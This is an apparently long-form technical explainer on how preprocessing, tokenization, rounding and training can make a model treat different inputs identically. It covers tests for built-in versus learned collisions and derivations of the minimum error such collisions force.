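# Inputs that a model's architecture cannot tell apart

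## When two inputs look the same to a model

Before a machine-learning model processes an input, software usually rewrites it, cuts it to size and turns it into numbers. The model's layers then combine those numbers into an answer. Two different inputs can become identical along the way. For example, some text systems apply NFKC, one of four normalization forms (rules for rewriting text into a standard form) that the Unicode Consortium publishes for Unicode, the character set behind most digital text. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) gives the example of a superscript 5 that becomes an ordinary 5. The same rule turns "10⁵", meaning ten to the fifth power, into "105", which is identical to the plain number 105.

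Suppose one user asks a language model whether 10⁵ is more than 1,000, and another asks whether 105 is. The correct answers are yes and no, but if NFKC normalization changes 10⁵ to 105 before the text reaches the model, both questions become the same input. A larger model or longer training would not help, because the input contains nothing to distinguish the two questions.

A collision is a pair of different inputs that receive exactly the same internal representation, and so the same output, or the same distribution over outputs if the model picks its answers partly at random. For example, NFKC normalization converts "10⁵" to "105" before the text reaches the model. This is a built-in collision, because the preprocessing causes it and it holds for any weights. A learned collision, exact or near, holds only for the particular weights that training produced. A collision class is the full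 set of inputs that a given stage maps to one representation. NFKC also converts subscripts and full-width digits to ordinary digits, so "10₅" and "１０５" belong to the same class as "10⁵" and "105".

Whether a deployed model has this collision depends on its tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbered units (tokens) that a language model processes. *SentencePiece* (2018), the paper that introduced the tokenizer library of that name, gives NFKC as the default normalization rule, and the library's documentation page *Use custom normalization rule* still gives a variant of it. DeepMind used NFKC for its language model Gopher but decided against it for later work. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, reports that NFKC turns superscript exponents into ordinary characters, which limits what the model can express and also changes the evaluation data. The change to the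 evaluation data makes the fault hard to notice, because a benchmark that has gone through the same normalizer no longer contains the exponents on which the model would fail.

Tokenizers have since moved away from NFKC. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 existing tokenizers and lists only one, that of the multilingual model XGLM, as applying it. Ten apply no Unicode normalization, and the other three use milder forms that leave superscripts unchanged. The pair is therefore more a clear example than a common bug in current models, but the same reasoning applies to every other kind of collision.

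### The argument, stage by stage

Treat the model as a chain of stages f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, where each stage works only on the result of the stage before it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe a neural network's layers in this way, and the same description fits the software in front of the layers. Write A(x) for the acceptable responses to an input x, meaning the set of outputs that would count as correct or safe for it. Then, for two inputs x and x′:

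1. Some stage gives the same result for x and for x′.
2. The next stage has nothing but that result to work on, so it too gives the same result for both, and so does every stage after it.
3. The model therefore produces one output, y, for both inputs.
4. If A(x) and A(x′) have no member in common, y lies outside at least one of them.
5. The model mishandles x, or x′, or both.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's size, training data or skill, but it does require all information about the input to pass through the normalizer. Suppose the system also includes a calculator that opens the user's original file, evaluates "10⁵" and returns 100,000. The difference between the inputs then bypasses the normalizer, and step 2 fails. A proof that a system merges two inputs must therefore account for the whole system, including its tools.

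Language models usually draw their words at random, and it is tempting to hope that a second or third draw will rescue the neglected input. It can't, at least not reliably. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, give the formula that settles the matter. They work with stochastic maps, functions that return a probability distribution instead of a single value. If f turns an input x into an intermediate result y, and g turns y into an output z, the two together give

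gf(z | x) = Σ g(z | y) · f(y | x), summed over all y.

The input x enters this sum only through f(y | x), so when f gives x and x′ the same distribution, the sum is the same for both at every output z. A single draw may suit the user who typed "10⁵", but it was equally likely for the user who typed "105". If no response suits both users, their probabilities of getting a right answer add up to at most 1, because both users' answers come from the same distribution. Taking a majority vote over many draws doesn't change this, because the vote is only another stage in the chain.

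### When a collision forces an error

Most collisions do no harm. A spam filter that lowercases its input merges "Free Money" with "free money", and nobody minds. A collision forces misbehaviour when three things hold together:

- some stage merges the inputs;
- their acceptable responses do not overlap;
- both inputs can occur in use.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes nearly the same division for models with built-in symmetry. Its example is a classifier of handwritten digits that ignores half-turns of the image. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so the merger is "correct". A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and both digits occur, so the labels conflict and the merger is "incorrect". The paper proves lower bounds on the resulting error. An upside-down 4 will not appear among the classifier's inputs, so that case is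 "extrinsic".

Their "incorrect" case is the one that meets all three conditions, though their setting is narrower than a safety analysis needs. They assume that each input has a single right answer, but many real tasks have a range of acceptable ones. They also assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as training inputs. An attacker can break that second assumption by giving the classifier an upside-down 4, or by reading a tokenizer's source code and typing a string that no training document contained. For safety purposes, "can occur" has to mean that somebody could supply the input, even if it has not yet appeared in the data.

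Designers have the most freedom to change the overlap condition. Suppose the model responds to the question about 1,000 by asking, "Do you mean one hundred and five, or ten to the fifth power?" If that reply is acceptable for both inputs, the proof of forced error no longer applies. The model may still fail, but training can now help. The user would do better to answer in words, since a second "10⁵" would go through the same normalizer. Whether a clarifying question is acceptable for both inputs depends on the application. A chat user may tolerate it, but a program that expects a number can't use it, and people who often type an ordinary 105 would soon tire of it.

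A model can correctly handle every input that can occur in a collision class only if a single response is acceptable for all of them. With more than two inputs, checking pairs is not enough. For example, if three merged inputs have acceptable responses {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair shares a response, but no response is acceptable for all three, so the model must mishandle at least one.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

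Collisions often come from a property that somebody wanted. A few terms from mathematics help to describe it.

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same result. For example, a cloakroom's ticketing is injective if every coat gets its own number, but not if every black coat gets ticket 12. A chain of injective stages has no collisions. Gastaldi and colleagues extend the definition to stochastic maps by requiring that two different inputs never share a possible result. This is stricter than ruling out collisions, because two inputs can share a possible result and still have different distributions, so later stages may still be able to tell them apart.

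A function f is invariant to a change g if applying g to the input leaves the output the same, so f(gx) = f(x). A suitcase weighs the same lying flat as standing up, so weight is invariant to turning. A function is equivariant if changing the input changes the output in the matching way, so f(gx) = g f(x). If a program draws an outline around the cat in a photograph, and the cat moves ten pixels to the right, the outline should move ten pixels to the right too. An equivariant model can still give different outputs for different inputs, as it does here, where the two outlines are in different places. If a later stage keeps only the outline's shape and discards its position, the result is invariant, and both photographs produce the same output.

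An orbit is the set of all inputs reachable from one input by the transformations to which a model is invariant. For example, if all that matters at a round table is who sits to each guest's left and right, the orbit of a seating plan is every plan you can get by moving everyone round by the same number of chairs. An invariant model gives every input in an orbit the same output, so each orbit lies within a single collision class. The class may be larger than the orbit, because the model can give other inputs the same output for other reasons.

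Designers build invariances into models to reduce the data needed for training. For example, the energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on which way it faces. A model without that symmetry has to learn this from examples of molecules in many orientations, while a model with it can learn from one orientation and apply the result to all of them. Wang and colleagues cite better generalization and sample efficiency as the reasons for the approach, which researchers have used in molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and robotics. Text normalization has a similar benefit. If a tokenizer rewrites the wide Latin letters in Japanese text as ordinary ones, the model doesn't have to learn each word twice.

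Treating two inputs as the same yields a saving only when the difference between them doesn't matter. The Unicode Consortium cautions that the normalization form NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" because it may erase distinctions that affect meaning. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026) gives the example of "8½", which reads as 81/2 after normalization.

### Adversarial examples and ambiguous inputs

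In a collision, a model fails to react to a difference that should matter. The better-known adversarial examples show the opposite failure, in which an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice and the classifier's answer changes. Jacobsen and colleagues compare the model with an "oracle", which can be a human judge. They use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a change that alters the oracle's verdict but leaves the model's internal values the same. Both kinds of failure occur in text. The benchmark of Altıntaş and colleagues includes an example of the better-known kind, a Cyrillic letter that looks just like a Latin "a", so a reader sees no change even though the tokenizer receives different characters.

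The images that Jacobsen and colleagues produced are learned collisions. The team trained an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final values split into a part that decides the class and a remainder that the decision ignores. They combined the deciding part from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but produced exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. A conventional network, ResNet-152, showed approximately the same weakness. The team traced the problem partly to the standard training objective and proposed another that reduces it. No training objective could separate "10⁵" from "105" after NFKC normalization, because NFKC converts the first to the second before the model receives it.

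An ambiguous input is a single input with more than one possible meaning. The date 07/08/2026 means 7 August to some readers and July 8 to others, and without context no reader can tell which the writer intended. A collision involves two inputs, each of which may be perfectly clear to anyone who sees the original, so the practical check is to show both originals to a careful person. A loose tile with a 6 on it, pulled from a bag, might be a 9, and only more context can settle which it is. On a form with a printed top edge, a person can easily tell which digit it is, but a classifier that ignores half-turns still loses the difference. The form contained the information needed, so a designer could have kept it.

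### Where merging can happen

Merging can occur at any point between the user's keystroke and the final output. In rough order of processing, the places to look are these:

| Stage | What happens there | Two inputs that can come out the same |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | Software joins instructions, user messages and tool results into one sequence | A marker that the software wrote, and the same marker typed by a user |
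| Normalization | A program rewrites text into a standard form | "10⁵" and "105" |
| Tokenization | The tokenizer turns text into numbered units | Two rare characters that both become the "unknown" token |
| Cutting or shrinking | Software drops or compresses whatever exceeds a size limit | Two contracts that differ only after the cut |
| Position handling | The model attaches information about order or place | "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", if the model keeps no record of order |
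| The layers | The network combines values, often by adding or averaging | Two lists of numbers with the same average |
| Rounding | The hardware stores a limited number of digits | Two values that differ only beyond the last stored digit |

Changing a later stage cannot restore a distinction that an earlier one has removed, so a repair has to start at the earliest stage that merges the inputs. Later stages may need changes too. Suppose an engineer replaces NFKC with a lossless form, but the tokenizer has no entry for superscript digits and turns each one into the unknown token. The model then receives different inputs for "10⁵" and "105", but the same input for "10⁵" and "10⁷", which NFKC had kept distinct.

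In language models, the evidence suggests that inputs become indistinguishable mostly in the early stages of processing. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers in *Nameless Tokenization* and found that, in all of them, text in a message can become a control token during prompt assembly. Control tokens are reserved tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a system message. Gastaldi and colleagues list lowercasing, stripping accents, removing punctuation and evening out spaces among the steps that make a tokenizer map different texts to the same tokens, even when its core algorithm appears sound in theory. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizer of the older model mBERT applies no Unicode normalization but still evens out whitespace and uses an unknown token, so a tokenizer can lose differences between inputs even without NFKC, a form of Unicode normalization.

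The layers of a standard language model rarely merge different inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for such models, different token sequences lead to different final internal states with probability one. The result assumes random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, and it covers sequences up to the model's length limit. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. The theorem starts from tokens, so it does not cover anything that happened to the text beforehand. It also guarantees only that the states differ, not that the model responds to the difference. Finally, it assumes exact real numbers, whereas hardware rounds at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the storage of a model's numbers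 at reduced precision, as one way to create collisions that the theorem otherwise rules out.

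## Testing whether a collision is built in or learned

Suppose two classifiers of handwritten digits each give the same scores to a 6 and to the same image turned upside down. The first runs its network on the image and on an upside-down copy, then adds the two sets of scores. The second has no such step, but its network was trained on randomly rotated images. Retraining on upright digits can fix the second classifier but not the first, because the first produces the same total for both images whatever its network's weights are.

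Anyone who has the code and can read the intermediate values can tell these cases apart as follows:

1. Run both inputs through the system and save everything that each stage passes on.
2. Compare the saved values in order of processing, and note the first stage at which they agree exactly.
3. If neither that stage nor any earlier one has trainable weights, as with a text normalizer, the collision is built in.
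4. Otherwise keep the code and the preprocessing, replace every weight with a fresh random number, and run both inputs again.
5. If the outputs of that stage now differ, the collision is not built in. If they agree, draw new weights and repeat.

Showing that two inputs get the same output under every draw of the weights requires a proof, which usually means finding the line of code responsible. In the first team's program, that line is the addition, which computes a + b for one image and b + a for the other. The second team's network will give the two images different scores at the first draw, which shows that its architecture can tell them apart.

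Step 1 includes the word "everything" because comparing only the last word's vectors can show a collision that doesn't exist. In a language model, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" start with the same vector for the last word, but their vectors for the middle word differ, and later layers mix those into the last word's vector. Step 4 includes "every weight" because training code often starts some weights at exactly zero, and a zero weight can merge inputs by itself.

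Step 2 takes little enough compute to run on many texts. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, computed the last-token vectors of about 100,000 texts at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models and found no two that were identical bit for bit at full precision.

### Why a few random draws are enough

If two inputs ever produce a real difference in output under random weights, their collision is not built in. Matching outputs are harder to interpret because the random weights might happen to merge two inputs that other weights would separate, although in a smooth network this has probability zero.

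For two fixed inputs x and x′, let h(θ) = F_θ(x) − F_θ(x′) be the difference between the network's outputs when its weights are θ. If the network consists of sums, products, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. It follows that h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in such a set.

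The model F(x) = tanh(w·x²), which has a single weight w, can have both kinds of collision. The inputs 1 and −1 give the same output at every w, because squaring maps both to 1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the difference in output is tanh(w) − tanh(4w), which is zero only at w = 0, so a random w will give them different outputs.

*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves that the zeros of h have no volume, using little more than calculus. Near a weight setting where h is zero but its slope isn't, the implicit function theorem implies that the zeros form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space of weights, so they have no volume. Where the slope is also zero, the same reasoning applies to one of h's derivatives. At every point, some derivative must be non-zero, since otherwise the power series would vanish and h would be zero everywhere. Countably many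 such surfaces therefore cover all the zeros, and together they still have no volume.

Von Strauss proves the same alternative for a whole layer: either some pair of prompts collides under all weights, or the layer separates every pair for almost all weights. For the same reason, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one separating weight setting for each pair of prompts to prove that transformers are injective.

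For text, then, one random draw of the weights would be enough if computers used exact numbers. Inputs that vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms, form infinitely many pairs, and a single draw may give the same output for some pairs that other weights would tell apart. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves a "finite witness theorem" for this case. If D numbers describe an input, then for almost any 2D + 1 random weight settings, any two inputs that give the same output under all of those settings do so under every setting. Ten atoms in space take 30 numbers, so 61 settings are enough. An engineer looking for built-in collisions can fix 61 settings and search for arrangements of atoms that give the same output under all of them.

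### ReLU and rounding

Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the argument from power series fails, and von Strauss leaves it out of the formal theorem. Because ReLU is flat for negative inputs, a unit can give two different inputs the same output by chance. For example, the unit ReLU(w·x + b) gives zero for both x = 1 and x = 2 whenever w + b and 2w + b are negative, which happens in about 45% of draws if w and b come from a standard normal distribution. One agreement is therefore very weak evidence that a collision is built in. Ten agreements in a row would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries, and a layer of ten such units has the same effect as ten draws.

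Amir and colleagues ran graph networks with random weights on 600 graphs from a standard collection. They compared the results with color refinement, a labelling procedure that serves as an exact test of which graphs such networks can tell apart. With each of three smooth activation functions, the networks matched color refinement on every graph, even when each node carried a single number. With ReLU, they failed to match it on 17 graphs with one number per node, on 5 with fifty numbers per node, and on none with a hundred.

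With ReLU, it is easy to confuse the claim that a certain pair of inputs collides under all weights with the claim that every setting of the weights makes some pair collide. Suppose a model applies a function to each number in a list and adds up the results. With plain ReLU, the lists {2, 2} and {1, 3} both give 4. With ReLU(x − 2), they give 0 and 1, so this collision is not built in. But the shifted function merges other pairs, such as {4, 4} and {3, 5}, and Amir and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear function leaves some pair merged. Retraining can therefore separate the pair an engineer is worried about, but it can't remove every collision from a model of this design.

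Rounding can hide a real difference or create a false one. In the experiment on graphs, the closest values that should have differed were about 0.0000001 apart, near the limit of 32-bit precision. A false difference could appear if the first team's digit classifier added up scores for four quarter-turns instead of two half-turns. The two images would produce the same four scores in a different order, and because a computer rounds after every addition, the totals might differ in the last digit. Running the test again with 64-bit numbers usually shows whether a difference is real, because the extra precision shrinks differences caused by rounding but not real ones.

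Rounding sometimes causes a collision. When von Strauss rounded the saved vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts became identical, but none did at 8 bits. The rounding was deliberately crude, with one scale for a whole layer, so the count doesn't estimate how many pairs would collide in commercial 4-bit models. Raising the precision while keeping the trained weights tests whether rounding caused a suspected collision. If the two inputs then give different values, it did.

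### Collisions that training produces

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues produced pairs of images with identical class scores, which are the classic example of learned collisions. A continuous function from an image's many pixels to 1,000 class scores has to merge some images, but training determines which ones. The team blamed cross-entropy, a training objective that rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. Once one feature is enough for that, using the others improves the objective little.

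To test the explanation, the researchers added one pixel to the border of each training image of a digit, in a position that revealed the answer. A standard network made no errors on such images, but with the pixel removed it got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were intact. The team's invertible network got 57.1% wrong. They then trained the same invertible architecture against a second classifier, which was trained to predict the digit from the values that the main network did not use for its decision. The main network could make this classifier fail only by moving all information about the digit into the scores it used for the decision. The error fell to 34.7%. Because the architecture had not changed, this is strong evidence that much of the fault came from training, though many errors remained.

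*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need an invertible network. It starts from one image, say a goose, and moves step by step towards another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step the program finds the direction in pixel space that would change the model's confidence in "goose" fastest, removes that direction from the planned move, and takes the rest. A small correction then makes up for any confidence lost. The last image looks like the terrier, but the model still classifies it as a goose.

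The team tried this on about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the final images differed from their targets by 0.008 on average, on a scale where 1 is the gap between black and white. The program's route from each original to its final image could bend, but confidence also stayed high along the straight line between them, averaging 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the originals. For a small vision transformer, the average along the straight line was 0.94.

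These paths are weaker evidence of collisions than the earlier picture pairs. The method keeps only the confidence in one class steady, so the other scores and the internal values may change. The end of the path is also an ordinary adversarial example when compared with the terrier instead of the goose. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that such paths exist even in untrained models because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If they are right, an engineer would learn little about training from finding a path and would still have to test the particular pair with fresh weights.

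Training a model to resist small changes to an image can make this kind of insensitivity worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across the triangle between an original and two of its final images. It averaged 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for one trained to resist small changes, though such training lowered it in the vision transformer. They also describe an earlier attack on a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. The attackers altered images within that limit until people saw different digits. Because the guarantee forced the classifier to keep its old answer, its agreement with people fell to 60%.

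### The same question in vision-language models

To answer a question about an image, a vision-language model typically turns the image into vectors with a vision encoder and passes them to a language model. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the samples.

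Zhang then compared stages, much as in step 2 above. On 83 of these samples, a simple classifier reading only the encoder's output could tell blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, while the model's most likely token changed on only 2–11% of them. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of more than 65 points, which overstates the contrast because guessing would give the classifier 50% accuracy. Still, the encoder had clearly kept some of the difference. The same language models reacted readily to blurring on other samples, so the architecture does not block the information, and these near-collisions are learned.

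An unchanged answer can still be correct. On one benchmark, the fifth of samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B reacted least had an error rate of 10.5%, while the fifth on which it reacted most had no errors. On another benchmark, the least reactive fifth had the lower error rate, 15% compared with 25%. The overlap condition from the previous section still has to be checked for each pair.

A test with coloured grids also points to a loss after the encoder. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to copy a grid of three colours as a table of numbers. GPT-5-mini copied 97% of 6×6 grids perfectly but no 9×9 grids. Gemini-3-Flash copied 97% of 9×9 grids perfectly but no 20×20 grids. Both companies have since released newer models. The team also examined the encoders of two open models. One of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, got only 35% of cells right on 12×12 grids, about the same as guessing.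 Yet a small network trained on its encoder's output recovered every cell of 32×32 grids, so the encoder had kept the information. The failure may not be a collision, because a model that loses track of its position while writing out a long table would fail in the same way. Following two grids that differ in one cell through each stage of the model would show whether it is a collision.

Comparing models can also hint at whether a collision is built in or learned. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests nine models that score how well a caption matches an image. Rewording a caption should leave the score about the same, and reversing its meaning should lower it. Models of the SigLIP family sometimes gave the reversed caption the higher score, while EVA02-CLIP and the large OpenCLIP models did much better. If models of similar design differ this much on the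 same captions, training is a more likely cause than architecture.

### When the training data leave two inputs interchangeable

Even when a network can separate two inputs, its training may not lead it to treat them differently. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) starts with a puzzle. Told that the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad, most people say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad.

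Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learning algorithm gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a change to words, here the swap of Y and Z in second place, so that τ(YY) = YZ. Write τ(D) for the training data with every word changed in this way and every rating kept. The proof needs two assumptions:

- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w): if both the training words and the test word undergo the swap, the rating stays the same;
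- τ(D) = D: the swap leaves the training data as they were.

It then takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first equality uses the second assumption, and the second equality uses the first. In the puzzle, no training word contains Y or Z, so the swap leaves D unchanged and the algorithm must give YZ and YY the same rating.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own slot, which holds a 1 if the letter is present and a 0 otherwise. The slots for Y and Z in second place hold 0 throughout training, so gradient descent doesn't adjust their weights. A penalty on large weights may shrink both alike, but otherwise they keep their random starting values, and nothing in those values favours YY over YZ.

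With random starting weights, the theorem guarantees that YY and YZ have the same distribution of ratings across trained networks, not that each network rates them equally. One network may rate YY above YZ by luck, but another is equally likely to do the reverse, so a network rates YY good and YZ bad at most half the time. The random-weights test won't detect this kind of collision, because almost any weights give the two words different scores. An engineer has to train several times from different starting weights and see whether the difference keeps changing sign, or look for a swap that leaves the training data unchanged. The same reasoning applies to two tokens that never occur in a language model's training data, since an embedding table works like one-hot encoding.

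Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, 40 times each. With one-hot encoding, the networks' ratings of new words showed no sign of the rule. The team then kept the networks and the task the same but gave each letter a random code with three 1s among 26 digits, so that Y and Z shared digits with letters in the training words. With these codes, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though not reliably.

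### Choosing a repair

| What the tests show | Cause | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs agree under every draw of weights, and the code explains why | Built-in collision | Changing the stage, passing the difference around it, or a response acceptable for both inputs |
| The outputs agree at the deployed precision and differ at a higher one | Rounding | More digits, or a finer scale |
| The outputs agree under the trained weights and differ under random ones | Learned collision | A different training objective, or examples that contrast the two inputs |
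| The outputs differ, but in a direction that changes from one training run to the next | Symmetry shared by algorithm and data | Examples or an encoding that break the symmetry |

Retraining can work in the last two rows, though never in the first, but it needs the right kind of data. A million more words made of the letters A to X would leave Y and Z as interchangeable as before. A single example, "AY is bad", breaks the symmetry, because swapping Y and Z turns it into "AZ is bad", which is not in the data. The theorem then no longer applies, although the network is unlikely to learn the rule from one example.

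Many teams build on a vision encoder or a language model that they can't alter. They can't remove a learned collision inside that component any more than they could a built-in one, so they have to work around it or ask the supplier to retrain.

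## Calculating the least error a collision forces

An engineer deciding whether to work around a collision or accept it needs to know how much damage it does. They can calculate part of this, the error floor, without running an experiment. The error floor is the smallest error any model can have once some stage has merged certain inputs. It depends only on which inputs share a representation, how often each input occurs and which responses are acceptable for each.

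### Two inputs with no acceptable response in common

Suppose a stage merges x and x′, and no response is acceptable for both. Let s be the probability that the model's output is acceptable for x, and s′ the probability that it is acceptable for x′. No output counts towards both, so, as with the questions about 10⁵ and 105, s + s′ is at most 1. The two failure probabilities therefore satisfy

(1 − s) + (1 − s′) = 2 − (s + s′) ≥ 1,

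and the larger of them is at least one half. A model can reach exactly one half on both inputs by tossing a fair coin between two answers. If it does better than that on one input, it does worse on the other.

If k inputs are merged and no two share an acceptable response, the same argument shows that the worst failure probability is at least 1 − 1/k. This bound is lower when some inputs share acceptable responses. In the earlier example with acceptable responses {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each response suits two of the three inputs, so the success probabilities add up to at most 2 and the worst failure probability is at least one third. A model reaches this minimum by giving a, b and c equally often.

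The average error also depends on how often each input occurs. If no two inputs share an acceptable response, the best policy is to always give a response that is acceptable for the most probable input, and the minimum error is 1 minus that input's probability. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove this for software that diagnoses mistakes in algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have worked out −(2²), or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If 60% of such pupils made the first mistake and 40% the second, any diagnosis based on that answer alone is wrong at least 40% of the time. Xu and Yu also prove that a longer chain of reasoning doesn't lower this minimum if the model generates it from the same question and answer. A follow-up question such as (−3)² can lower it, because the two mistaken rules then give different answers, −9 and −6.

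Some stages, such as those that add random noise, merge inputs only part of the time. The floor then depends on the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two resulting distributions assign to any one event. *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) restates the classic bound that the average error for two equally likely inputs is at least (1 − d)/2. An exact collision has d = 0 and a floor of 0.5, while d = 0.2 gives a floor of 0.4. If a network without randomness gives two inputs different vectors, d is 1 and the floor is zero, however small the difference. A learned near-collision of this kind may still cause many errors.

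### When the answer is a number

Let the correct answers for two merged inputs be the numbers a and b, and let the model output c for both. The distance from a to b by way of c can't be shorter than the direct distance, so

|c − a| + |c − b| ≥ |a − b|.

The larger of the two errors is therefore at least |a − b|/2, and only the midpoint achieves this. For the mean squared error with equally likely inputs, write m for the midpoint (a + b)/2. Then

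½(c − a)² + ½(c − b)² = (c − m)² + (a − b)²/4.

The first term is zero when c = m, so the least possible error is (a − b)²/4. If the inputs occur with probabilities w and 1 − w, the least possible error is w(1 − w)(a − b)². Drawing c at random can't reduce the error below these limits, because they hold for every value of c and therefore for any average over those values.

Suppose a program reads bacterial counts from laboratory reports, and a normalizer turns both 10⁵ and 105 into "105". The correct values differ by 99,895, so the worst error is at least 49,947.5. The program can only achieve that minimum by reporting 50,052.5, which is wrong for every patient. Training on squared error also pushes a model towards a value between the two. With absolute error, the best answer is the more common of the two values, which is right for some patients.

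### Orbits and other collision classes

Wang and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of inputs. Take a classifier that is invariant to some set of transformations, and suppose each input has one correct label. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, y.
2. It is wrong on all inputs in the orbit whose correct label is not y.
3. The probability of those inputs is smallest when y is the label with the most probability in the orbit.
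4. Orbits do not overlap, so the remaining probabilities add up.

In symbols, with P for probability,

floor = Σ [ P(orbit) − max over y of P(inputs in the orbit with label y) ],

where the sum runs over all orbits. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

Their worked example has four inputs and a classifier whose output stays the same when x₀ is swapped with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and opposite labels. The best choice for that orbit is the label of x₁, which leaves an error of 0.3. The other two inputs share a label and add no error, so the minimum total error is 0.3. The classifier can reach this minimum if it can compute any function that respects the swap.

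Only step 1 mentions symmetry, and that step holds for any collision class, so the formula also works for texts that a tokenizer merges. When an input has several acceptable responses, the best output is the one most likely to be acceptable across the collision class. With two labels, the least error is the Bayes error. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives the standard formula, which averages the smaller of the two label probabilities over everything the classifier can receive.

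For numerical targets, the single output that minimizes average squared error on an orbit is the mean of its correct answers, and the remaining error is their variance. Wang and colleagues' regression bound is the sum of these variances, each weighted by its orbit's probability. Two equally likely targets a and b have variance (a − b)²/4, which is the minimum error derived above.

The bound for equivariant models uses the variance of the targets after the transformation is undone. Suppose a robot should move 3 cm to the right both in some scene and in its mirror image. A mirror-equivariant network that outputs c for the first scene must output −c for the second. Undoing the mirroring makes the targets 3 and −3, which have mean 0 and variance 9. The network therefore does best by keeping the robot still, with a typical error of 3 cm. This isn't a collision, because the network can give the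 two scenes different outputs, but the architecture still forces an error.

Variance also gives a lower bound on error in the reverse case, where the correct answer has a symmetry that the model lacks. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) proves that a model's mean squared error over an orbit is at least the variance of its predictions over that orbit, after undoing the transformations. An engineer can rotate a molecule several ways and calculate this bound from the variance of the predicted energies, without knowing the true energy.

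### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang and colleagues classify each combination of an input x and a transformation g, where x can occur. Write f for the correct answer:

| Type | Condition | Digit under a half-turn | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | gx can occur, and f(gx) = g f(x) | 0 becomes 0 | None |
| Incorrect | gx can occur, and f(gx) ≠ g f(x) | 6 becomes 9 | The smaller of the two probabilities |
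| Extrinsic | gx does not occur | 4 becomes an upside-down 4 | None |

For a classifier, a half-turn should not change the label, so g f(x) is just f(x). If all ten digits are equally common and a half-turn makes every 6 into some 9 in the data, the digits 6 and 9 together have probability 0.2. The classifier must get at least half of these wrong, so its error is at least 10%.

The researchers tested this on printed digits with a network that ignores quarter-turns and mirror flips. Its accuracy was 92.5%, above the supposed maximum of 90%. It got 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s right, while an ordinary network got about 95% and 96%. The researchers suggest that a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. If so, the two images are not in the same orbit, and the true minimum error is below 10%. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that an engineer can easily overstate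 the minimum error by treating similar inputs as identical.

Extrinsic equivariance does not increase the minimum error, but it can still raise or lower accuracy. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, trained networks to recognize how far three toy ducks had turned between two images. When the camera was tilted, rotating an image was no longer equivalent to rotating the ducks, yet a rotation-invariant network still outperformed a conventional one, especially with little training data.

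In the later work, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of gray, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data, and the least error the symmetry forced was zero. But a mirror-equivariant network could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a conventional network.

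### How close real networks come to the floor

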